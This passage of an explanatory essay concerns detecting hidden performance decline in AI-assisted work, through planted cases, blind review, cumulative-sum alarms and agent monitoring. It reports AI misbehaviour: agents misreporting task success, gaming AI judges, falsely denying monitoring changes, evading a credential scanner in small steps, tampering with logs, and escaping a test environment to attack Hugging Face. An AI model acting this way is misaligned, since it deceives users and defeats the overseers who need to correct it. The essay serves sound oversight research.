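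In one session, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only after the user objected that its code was discarding every instruction meant to create a table. A user who checked only that the code had changed would have missed the problem.

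Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. The analysis covers only claims that users noticed, which may differ from those nobody caught.

The facts that users lacked were often in a record of the agent's actions that they had no time to read. Yang and colleagues built an AI detector that compares the agent's report with its earlier actions. The detector scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed claims and false alarms.

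Neither study trained a model, so they can't show that human feedback caused the false reports. Yang and colleagues do mention a case in which training had a similar effect. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how software tools would respond to an agent, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Some judges are harder to sway. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, persuasive answers that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

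Training can also reduce misleading behaviour, at least in tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They then trained two models to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

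These models are now old, and OpenAI warned that some serious failures remained. It also warned that the models may have become better at recognising tests. If so, users could not infer from the low rates how the models behave outside tests.

According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had falsely denied making a change that affected its own monitoring. The company thinks this could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, but it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

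## Tests and statistics that detect hidden decline

To catch a hidden decline, an organisation has to measure the AI, the people and the joint system separately, because an improvement in one part can hide a decline in the other. In the earlier example, a doctor and an AI system together found 97% of bowel growths. They would still find 97% if the doctor's own rate fell from 70% to 50% while an update raised the AI's share of the remaining growths from 90% to 94%. The hospital would see no change in the joint rate, but an AI outage would then lower it by 47 percentage points instead of 27.

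Everyday checking rarely produces the separate figures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases. A radiologist can correct every faulty report and still not know that such reports are three times as common as last year.

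### Planting cases with known answers

The most direct way to find out whether people catch errors is to plant some. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

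A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had projected the threat. If so, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If not, staff inspect the bag itself. The system records every projected threat as a hit or a miss.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on projected threats also found more of the real items, so the scores reflect a useful skill.

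The scores also overstate how well screeners perform. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, while their average hit rate for projected threats rose to about 90%. One possible reason is that some projections look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found visible flaws in 24% of them, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the solid heel of a shoe.

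However, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that these flaws made little difference. The only flaw that helped screeners was a threat lying at an odd angle to everything around it. Without such images, the miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Including easy bags, with few items, made a bigger difference. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left them out, and a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag.

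Judging one person takes many planted cases. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. As hit rates rose, the number needed grew from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because scores close to the maximum barely distinguish one screener from another. A reliability of 0.9 is advisable when a low score can lead to compulsory retraining, but in the last half-year that would have taken 728 projected threats, more than any screener had.

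Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. The airport was required to replace only a small part of its collection each year. Such a test could hide a decline if people learn its images while getting worse at finding real threats. A screener who stopped every bag would also get a perfect hit rate, so false alarms need to be counted too. The system could not separate these from bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

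An employer can test how well people supervise an AI by planting wrong AI outputs. The bank in the reliance model could add payments with known labels and wrong suggestions to its reviewers' queue, then count how many of those suggestions they reject. If they rejected 20 of 100, the bank could estimate the rejection rate at 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points. It would have to remove the planted payments before anyone acted on them.

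Planted cases reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to test. If fraudsters change their methods, the AI and the reviewers can score as well as ever on planted cases based on last year's frauds while missing frauds that use the new methods.

### Blind review of a random sample

Checking a random sample of real work can reveal errors that nobody anticipated. Suppose a radiology department has a second radiologist read one in ten chest X-rays, chosen at random by a computer. The sample includes films on which the AI and the first radiologist agreed, and the second radiologist sees neither answer. Comparing the new readings with the AI's original output gives the AI's error rate, and comparing them with the final reports gives the delivered error rate. The difference between the two rates shows how many errors the first radiologist is correcting. The department can't calculate this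 difference if its software overwrites the AI's original output with the corrected version.

Hiding the AI's answer matters because seeing it could lead the reviewer to make the same mistake, as misleading predictions did with the nurses. A fresh reading of the film also avoids the distortion caused when staff act on alerts and change the outcome. But it works only if the record shows the right answer, which an X-ray can do but a treated patient's chart often cannot.

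Random review becomes more important when the AI works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers letting AI report normal X-rays in the UK without a radiologist. Hospitals would then lose their usual discrepancy audits, because there would be no radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. The article suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. It warns that waiting for reports of harm would probably not be enough, since people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

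The main drawback of having experts review a sample of films is the time it takes. If the AI has taken over the reading entirely, reviewing one film in ten uses up a tenth of the time saved. Rare errors require larger samples. If the AI misses an abnormality on one "normal" film in 200, a review of 100 such films will find no misses about 61% of the time. Even 300 films without a miss are compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

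Reviewers make mistakes too. If they misread 3% of films, an AI with a true error rate of 5% will appear to have a rate of 7.7%, and one with a true rate of 15% will appear to have a rate of 17.1%. Both estimates are too high, but the rise is still obvious. A more serious problem is a reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI, because those errors never show up as disagreements.

### Working without the AI from time to time

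To learn how well people perform unaided, an organisation needs them to do some of the work without AI. The Polish colonoscopy centres did this during their trial.

Measuring people's work without AI can reveal a decline in their skill far sooner than measuring their joint results with it. If the AI keeps catching 90% of growths, the doctor's decline adds 20 missed growths per 100 with the AI off, but only about two with it on, which could easily be chance.

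The best time to measure unaided performance is before staff start using AI, because it may be impossible later. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026) studied radiotherapy departments in eight English hospital trusts, most of which used AI software to outline the healthy organs that radiation should spare. No department adopted the software during the study, so the researchers could not compare the same staff before and after, and returning AI users to manual outlining "was not feasible". They relied partly on manual outlines from two departments that did not use AI. This comparison can suggest what the software contributes, but it cannot show whether its users have lost any skill.

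Switching the AI off deprives some patients of its benefit. Testing people on archived cases or in a simulator avoids this, but people who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual. They may also concentrate harder on days without AI, which would hide a decline in everyday attention. In other settings, people may refuse to work without AI, as many of METR's developers did. Days without AI also give people practice, which may slow the decline being measured.

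### Recording the person's judgement first

An organisation can measure people's own judgement without withholding the AI from anyone. The software records each person's provisional answer before displaying the AI's, then lets the person change their mind. Each case yields the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final answer.

Suppose the bank records these for its reviewers and fully investigates 1,000 payments a year to find out which were fraudulent.

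| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's first answer is right | 80% | 70% |
| AI's answer is right | 90% | 92% |
| Reviewer gives up a wrong answer when the AI is right | 160 of 180 | 248 of 276 |
| Reviewer gives up a right answer when the AI is wrong | 50 of 80 | 38 of 56 |
| Final answer is right | 91% | 91% |

The final accuracy is the same in both years, but the reviewers' own accuracy has fallen by 10 points. The bank would discover this only when the AI failed. The table also shows how often the AI misleads people who had the right answer, which neither the AI's accuracy nor the joint accuracy would show.

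This method adds time to each case, though the bank could use it on a random tenth of them. Some people may also put little effort into an answer they can revise seconds later, which would make the unaided baseline look worse than it is. Others may become attached to their first answer and resist good advice. The method also does not suit all work. An editor who had to translate each passage before seeing the program's draft would gain little from the program.

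### The cumulative-sum alarm

Whichever audit an organisation uses, it has to decide when a run of errors is more than bad luck. A standard method is the cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score $S$ and updates it after each checked case:

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t\bigr), \qquad w_t = \ln \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{decline})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{no decline})}.$$

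The score $w_t$ added to $S$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the observation is if performance has declined than if it has not. The alarm sounds when $S$ reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose a translation program normally gets 5% of passages wrong, and its owner wants to know if that rises to 15%. An error is three times as likely after the decline, so it adds $\ln 3 = 1.10$ to $S$. A correct passage is slightly less likely (85% against 95%), so it subtracts 0.11. About ten correct passages therefore cancel one error, and $S$ stays near zero while errors are rare. Because $S$ cannot go below zero, a long run of correct passages cannot push it so low that a later alarm is delayed.

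With a threshold of 4, four errors among seven checked passages are enough to sound the alarm. After a decline to 15%, $S$ rises on average by

$$0.15 \times 1.10 - 0.85 \times 0.11 \approx 0.07$$

per checked passage, so the alarm comes after roughly 57 of them. (The true average is slightly lower, because the floor at zero gives $S$ a small boost.) If the owner checks one passage in ten, the program will have translated about 570 passages by then.

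Errors sometimes cluster by chance, which can trigger an alarm even when nothing has changed. Raising the alarm threshold makes these false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real decline.

| Threshold | Checked passages until the alarm, after a rise to 15% | Checked passages between false alarms, at a steady 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 43 | about 520 |
| 4 | about 57 | about 1,500 |
| 5 | about 71 | about 4,200 |

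Raising the threshold by one point adds about 14 passages of delay and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. That usually seems worthwhile, but the right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. A threshold of 3 may be fine if someone simply checks another 50 passages, because a false alarm then does little harm, but an organisation that switches the AI off will want a higher one.

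False alarms also add up across systems. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that their team at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has released 17 algorithms into its radiology practice. If a hospital checked 1,500 cases a year for each of 17 algorithms, a threshold of 4 would produce about 17 false alarms a year, and a threshold of 5 would produce about six. Staff who investigate repeated false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

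The alarm works best for the decline it was designed to detect. If the program's error rate rises only to 8%, the alarm will go off after about 250 checked passages on average. The alarm also depends on 5% being the correct normal error rate. An owner who estimates that rate after the program has already got worse will mistake the decline for normal performance.

### Why an alarm on the delivered error rate fails

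In the repair model, the program's error rate tripled, but the rate of errors reaching readers rose only from 1.0% to 1.05% because the editors did extra work. The same alarm could therefore miss the decline if it were applied to the errors that reach readers, even though those are the errors the owner ultimately cares about.

An alarm designed to detect that difference would add 0.049 to $S$ for each error and subtract 0.0005 for each correct passage. After the decline, $S$ would rise on average by about 0.000012 per checked passage, so it would take roughly 320,000 checked passages to reach 4. The alarm on the program's own output detects the same decline after 57 passages.

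The owner could instead set the alarm for a rise in the delivered error rate from 1% to 3%, which it would detect after about 300 checked passages. But in the repair model, the delivered rate reaches 3% only when the program's error rate has reached 18% and the editors have run out of time, so the alarm would sound only after the margin was gone.

The owner therefore needs a separate alarm for each part, such as one for errors in the program's original drafts and one for planted errors that the editors miss. Two alarms also help the owner tell whether the program or the editors have got worse, which a single alarm on their combined result would not show.

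### How often anyone checks medical AI

Organisations that do not monitor an AI system after they start using it can miss serious errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. According to the review, clinicians cannot judge a model's performance across a whole population because they see alerts one patient at a time.

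The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has acknowledged the general problem. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that many AI devices are evaluated "primarily through retrospective testing or static benchmarks", which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency asked how organisations detect a decline in practice, what prompts them to look more closely, and how users' behaviour affects performance over time. The last question is relevant here because answering it means measuring users as well as devices. The request was for discussion only, and the FDA stressed that it was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

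Evidence from before deployment is also limited. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness. Many hospitals therefore have little evidence of how well a device should perform, which makes it harder to choose the normal error rate used to set an alarm.

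Hospitals report more checking than these figures might suggest. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey that included questions about predictive models. Among hospitals that used such models, the share that had checked accuracy for all or most of them rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that had checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% reported monitoring models after introducing them.

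These figures probably overstate how many hospitals would notice a hidden decline. Hospitals reported them, usually through the chief information officer. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that respondents indicated what proportion of their models had undergone each kind of evaluation with local data. A hospital could therefore count an occasional look at average accuracy as monitoring. The questions were about the models, so the answers do not show how many hospitals measure their clinicians' unaided performance. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. A hospital that does not know who built a model may not know whom to ask when the model starts to fail.

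Smaller studies are less encouraging. In the study of eight English trusts, only two radiotherapy departments reported auditing their work with AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes monitoring of radiology AI as often "manual, reactive, and ad hoc", for example when it relies on informal feedback from users. Routine checks can find serious problems. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* reports that a speaker at a 2026 European radiology congress described an AI system that missed between 70% and 100% of positive cases in some subgroups of patients. The subgroups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but an overall average could have hidden the problem completely.

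Professional bodies have begun to help hospitals monitor their AI systems. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives British radiology departments step-by-step instructions. In the United States, the American College of Radiology runs the Assess-AI registry, which lets hospitals compare their AI's performance with that of other sites (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Such a registry can reveal that an AI system has got worse at one hospital. It is less likely to reveal a decline that affects every hospital at once, such as one caused by a faulty update, unless it also compares results with those of earlier years.

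There is still no agreement on who should do the monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that the more than 100 replies to the FDA's request were divided. Manufacturers opposed a universal duty to monitor devices. One of their associations argued that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves after release, may need no monitoring. Hospitals and surgeons thought monitoring was the manufacturers' job, and the American Hospital Association added that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, may lack the staff for it.

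The argument about locked models is weak, because a model that never changes can still become less accurate when the patients or scanners change, and its users can lose skill. The hospitals have a better case, since a manufacturer can compare a model's errors across many sites and spread the cost. But a manufacturer cannot easily plant wrong outputs in a hospital's queue, ask its radiologists to read some films without the AI, or record their first impressions. Manufacturers could do most of the measuring of the AI, but hospitals would still have to measure their own staff. A rural hospital with a single radiologist would need outside help even for that, because it has nobody to do a blind review.

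## Displays, logs and reports that share information during operation

Audits can show that an AI system has got worse over several months, but a person who has to act in the next minute needs information immediately. The information people need depends on their jobs. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. An emergency doctor needs to see the regions the software has highlighted in the patient's scan and its estimated probability of a bleed. A senior radiologist who audits diagnoses needs records from many patients, and a clinical safety officer needs to know whether the software's performance is drifting.

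Sending all of this to everyone would not help. An emergency doctor cannot tell from a chart of last year's error rates whether this scan shows a bleed, and reading the chart takes time. People also need the power to act on what they learn. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A doctor who can see that the software is failing but cannot switch it off or report it is in that position.

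### Finding the exchanges that can fail

Larwood and colleagues propose a way to find information gaps while engineers are still designing a system. Analysts draw a diagram with one lane for the person and one for the machine, each divided into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where information crosses between the lanes, apply a general list of possible failures to each crossing, and adapt those failures to the specific job. Finally, they trace the causes and effects of each failure.

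Some items on the list concern the machine's output. They cover whether the output is usually acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. They also cover whether the machine reports its uncertainty and whether it gets worse gradually or suddenly near the edge of the conditions it was built for. The other items concern whether the person uses the output as the designers intended, uses it for something else, or ignores it.

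In one hypothetical example, an AI system helps air traffic controllers schedule an airport's runway. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, the controller and the AI each work out where to fit it into the landing sequence. The controller then sees the AI's recommendation and decides. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy, complex workload missed a chance to land it earlier.

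The AI's recommended sequence could keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. According to Larwood and colleagues, a controller who cannot make sense of the sequence may accept it anyway, or may learn after several such experiences to ignore the AI altogether. Possible causes include unusual data that the designers barely planned for and small input changes that keep reordering the sequence.

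A recommended sequence that keeps changing is fairly easy to fix. Suppose the AI recommends the sequence that causes the least delay, and the two best would cause 20 and 21 minutes. Each new estimate of an arrival time could swap them. If the system changes its recommendation only when another sequence would save at least three minutes, the display stays steady and the added delay is less than three minutes. This hides that the two sequences are almost equally good, so the screen could mark them as a near-tie.

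Larwood and colleagues do not test whether analysts find more failures with the method than without it. The runway failures they list also concern only what the AI shows the controller. Information can also fail to reach the AI. If a pilot radios the controller that the aircraft has 20 minutes of fuel left, and the AI never receives this, it will schedule the aircraft like any other.

### Telling the AI what it cannot observe

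The simplest remedy at the airport would be a button marked "low fuel", but a way to report a fact is useful only if the report changes the system's output. The model that rated slopes had no input for cracks, so an inspector's note in a comments box would leave its 5% risk unchanged. Retraining it to use cracks would take records of many cracked slopes. Until the county has those records, it could add a simple rule that closes the road whenever an inspector reports a crack, whatever the model's rating. The screen should then show the inspector that the road's status has changed, because otherwise the inspector cannot tell whether the system processed the report or lost it.

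Reported facts also go out of date, as when a fire burns out or engineers repair a crack, so each report needs a date and someone who can withdraw it. Limits on an AI agent, by contrast, should last but may disappear, as Summer Yue's instruction did. Software could store these limits separately and supply them to the agent again each time it condenses the record of a session. It could also show the user which limits the agent's current input contains, which would have shown Yue that hers was missing. Neither measure would guarantee that the agent obeys.

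More communication can have side effects. Garber and colleagues showed that an AI may defer to people less often when it can send more messages. Reports from the public can also be false. For example, someone who wants a quieter street could report a fire there to divert traffic. A county could reasonably let one inspector close a road, but a navigation company may want several reports before it reroutes thousands of drivers.

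### Showing how much margin is left

Results can look steady until the margin is gone, as they do when an autopilot works harder and harder to hold its course, so it makes sense to display the margin itself. The translation editors, for example, could make at most 150 repairs per 1,000 passages. If they made 120 two months ago, 130 last month and 140 this month, readers would still see about the same number of mistakes, but the time left would be

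$$\frac{\text{limit} - \text{current effort}}{\text{monthly increase in effort}} = \frac{150-140}{10} = 1 \text{ month}.$$

A warning based on time left is more useful than one based on effort alone. Suppose the company needs two months to hire another editor. A warning at 130 repairs gives it two months if repairs rise by 10 a month, but only about 20 days if they rise by 30. A warning that sounds when two months are left would come at 130 repairs in the slower case and 90 in the faster one. It would also produce more false alarms, because one month of unusually hard texts can look like a trend.

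This calculation requires a known limit, which many AI systems do not have. Larwood and colleagues suggest that a system could instead notify people as it nears the edge of the conditions its designers planned for, but they acknowledge that this edge can be hard to detect. The system cannot detect it if the deciding fact is missing from the input, as with the cracked slope. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US Air Force, nevertheless recommends making a system's limits visible to its users. According to the review, most research on explaining AI has served developers, with far less attention to people who use AI at work.

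An alarm before handover can help people notice that something is wrong, but to understand the problem they also need an account of what the automation was doing. A coding agent that gives up after ten attempts could list the tests that still fail and the files it has left half-changed, though no message can restore skills that the person taking over has lost.

The warning must also come early enough for the person to understand the situation and act. If a remote operator needs 40 seconds to understand the traffic around a driverless car, a warning 10 seconds before a junction is too late unless the car can stop safely and wait.

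### What experiments on transparency have found

In Fitri Trapsilawati's air traffic experiment, participants coped much better with the aid's first bad recommendation when they had a side view of aircraft altitudes. The aid was wrong in one of six test rounds, making it about 83% reliable. The researchers also asked participants questions such as how high one aircraft was relative to another. Those with the side view answered better even when the aid made no mistakes, so the view seems to have helped by improving their understanding of the traffic.

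Wickens presents the side view as a possible "free lunch" because it reduced the harm from the automation's failures without losing its benefits. Giving the automation less to do would also reduce that harm, but would sacrifice some of the benefits. However, Wickens notes that the experiment did not test what happens when a simpler aid, which only describes the traffic, makes a mistake. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a decision aid with a side view is safer than a simpler aid.

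In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested whether people judge an AI's advice better if they first see the situation for themselves. Volunteers decided whether a probe should land on Mars. Some saw no briefing, some saw a briefing on satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some saw the briefing and had to answer questions about it. Everyone then looked at six charts of the proposed landing, made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. Ninety people worked with an AI that was always right, and another 90 with one that was right 60% of the time.

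Before they saw the perfect AI's recommendation, people who had no briefing agreed with it in roughly 60% to 85% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% for those who had one. After they saw it, average agreement was about 90% in every group, so a manager who looked only at final decisions would have concluded that the briefing had no effect.

When the AI made mistakes, people who had the briefing were significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, though they still followed it in about 40% of cases. If they also accepted 95% of the right advice, their joint accuracy would be $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 81\%$, well above the AI's 60%. The briefing had no statistically significant effect on final agreement across right and wrong advice together. This kind of improvement may not show up in overall agreement, because people who use AI well agree with it more when it is right and less when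 it is wrong.

The imperfect AI failed only in particular weather. The briefing showed the weather, so it gave people the clue they needed to spot the errors, as the side view did for the air traffic participants. A briefing without that clue might have helped much less. Volunteers needed no relevant experience to take part, and each group had only about 15 people.

### Workload, and the case for automating fully or not at all

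People with the briefing also reported more effort and mental demand. This did little harm because they had unlimited time, but a controller dealing with a fuel emergency does not. Reading extra information can even take up the time people need to correct mistakes. If translation editors spent ten more seconds on the background of each of 1,000 passages, they would have almost three fewer hours for corrections. They would need much less time if they saw the background only for passages where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those giving the dose of a medicine.

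Young and Stanton (2023) argue in *To automate or not to automate* that designers should avoid the problem by leaving a task to people until automation can take it over completely and with perfect reliability. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle because control should pass from people to machines in one step. Partial automation helps most when people need it least, and it leaves them to step in when it can no longer handle the task, even though they no longer get the practice they need to do so.

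Under their principle, machines can take over small sub-tasks that need little conscious thought, such as controlling a car's traction, and the same sensors can inform people. Adaptive cruise control, for example, measures the distance to the car in front and adjusts the speed. Young and Stanton would have it show drivers the distance and relative speed, or warn them, and leave drivers to work the pedals. Drivers would then have information that otherwise only the machine would have, and the machine would not have to hand control back to them.

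Young and Stanton cite models in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, so delaying them could mean more deaths. They reply that such estimates may overlook the human problems that automation creates. That is a fair point, but those problems could reduce the benefit without eliminating it. Their article is a short review with no new experiment, and the evidence for the lumberjack claim, that more automation makes failures worse, is mixed and disputed.

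Perfect reliability is also too strict a standard. Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, which Young and Stanton thought could be decades away, yet the cars still sometimes send queries to staff about dark traffic signals. A company that waited until its cars never needed help might wait forever. Language models also make it hard to separate informing people from deciding for them. A program that summarises a patient's records selects which facts the doctor will see. The principle works best for tasks like following another car, where a sensor can display a measurement that a person can easily act on.

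### Logs and monitors for AI agents

An AI agent may take thousands of actions before anyone reads its report. An action log records what the agent did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. People can check the report against the log, but the log helps only if someone or something examines it.

Recording everything AI agents do can be expensive. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities and check their credit histories. Storing every reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents would soon become impractical. The records would also be spread across companies that do not share them. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents most heavily and agreeing on a common record format that includes which model ran, which tools it used and what data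 it accessed.

Companies already sample computer network traffic, for example by logging one packet in 1,000. Sampling can reveal a trend, but it is a poor way to catch a single harmful act. If an agent sends one customer's file to the wrong person, a log of one action in 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. A light check on every action is better for catching such errors. Anthropic reduced the extra computing needed for one safeguard from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light one flagged. The weakness is that the thorough check never runs on anything the light one lets through.

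Checking actions one at a time can miss a violation even when each check works as intended. OpenAI reports that a scanner blocked one of its long-running models from using a login credential it was not supposed to use, and that the model then got past the scanner through a series of steps that each looked harmless. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far, so that several small signs can add up to a warning, as in a cumulative-sum alarm. When the monitor detects a possible attempt to evade a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the run and decides whether to continue it.

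OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company rated all the misses low severity. OpenAI gives no figures, and the model may not have misbehaved again in every replay. The severity ratings also deserve some caution, because in one missed case the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, and did no damage only because the command timed out.

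Pausing can interrupt a lot of good work. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, ten of which cross a limit. A monitor that catches nine of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 109 alerts, of which 100 are false. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each would take about nine hours. OpenAI's first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since made it interrupt less often. Srikumar and Nguyen write that cybersecurity analysts face so many alerts, thousands a day, that they routinely miss important ones.

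Sending each alert to the user spreads the work of reviewing them and lets someone who knows the task decide. But that person also wants the task finished, and after 20 false alarms may approve the next run without looking. A company could plant some test alerts to check for this.

### When AI has to summarise the logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. It asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate part of the incident. More than 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and more than 700 had joined the attack.

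The investigators had to study over a thousand very long transcripts, far more than they could read. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who did most of this analysis, says they had to rely on AI systems about as capable as the agents they were investigating. The AI systems' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Each system could process only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, so none had the whole story. The investigators checked the most important claims by hand, but discovered some central parts of the story only during their last visit to OpenAI, when they obtained much more complete data.

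Kahn reports that OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs. METR found that the agents had also tried to tamper with logs, which is a good reason to store them where agents cannot change them.

Kahn concludes that using AI to monitor other AI systems' reasoning may not be an effective defence, and that strict permissions and network traffic monitoring look more sensible. The investigation supports his caution but does not directly test a monitor like OpenAI's, because reconstructing what hundreds of agents did over several days is much harder than determining whether one agent has broken a stated limit. Greenblatt thinks the investigators eventually got a fairly good overall picture. But they could spend days checking the AI's claims, whereas a user whose session has just paused may have a few minutes.

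A summary of a log is more useful if it cites the entries behind each claim, because an investigator can then check the claims that matter most. Checking those claims does not reveal what the summary left out, so someone also has to read a random sample of the log itself.

### Training models to admit their failures

Logs would matter less if models reliably reported their own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to do this. After a version of GPT-5 answered a question, the researchers asked it for a separate report, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions anything uncertain. Another model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the original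 answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting a fault.

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to score the model's answers. The model learned to fool the judge, so its scores rose while its answers got worse. Over the same period, its confessions improved until it admitted nearly all its failures to follow instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account is usually easier to support with evidence than an invented one.

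Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it 4.4% of the time. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all answers, not of violations. The share of violations that went unconfessed would have been about 9% if the model had broken instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it had done so in a tenth of them.

Most of the misses were honest mistakes. OpenAI found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they had been confused than when they had broken an instruction on purpose. Confessions therefore work best when the model has the relevant fact and the user does not. They cannot reveal a fact that the model also lacks, such as the crack in the slope. An agent that had lost an instruction would probably also leave it off the list of instructions it was supposed to follow. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and had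 not yet trained models to confess at large scale.

A model's reports of its own failures can be unreliable when training does not reward them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same method. The model could already admit failure when training began, but the training rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 resulting versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

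Suppose two versions of an AI system each fail 600 tasks out of 1,000. One reports 90% of its failures, which leaves users unaware of 60, while the other reports 26%, which leaves them unaware of 444. A company that compared only success rates would see no difference and could replace the first version with the second in a routine update.

Tiny technical changes could produce such differences. Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which would make no difference if computers did arithmetic exactly. Across six groupings, the share of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85%. The share also varied widely when the researchers restarted training from the same halfway point with different random choices.

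The study gives some reason to think that direct training would help. A polite phrase unrelated to failure appeared from 0% to 90% of the time when no rule governed its use. When the researchers trained the model to use the phrase after one marker and omit it after another, 19 of the 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Confessions, which Feng and colleagues did not test, are closer to the second case because training rewards them explicitly. The researchers also found that penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers made its admissions more consistent, although the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles.

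Most of the experiments used models far smaller than those people use at work, and a test with a larger model included only eight versions. Even so, developers can easily repeat the important measurement each time they retrain a model, by giving it tasks it will fail and counting how many failures it reports.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this sharing for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Most translation programs are not in this group. The Act's credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection, so the requirement may not cover the bank's reviewers either.

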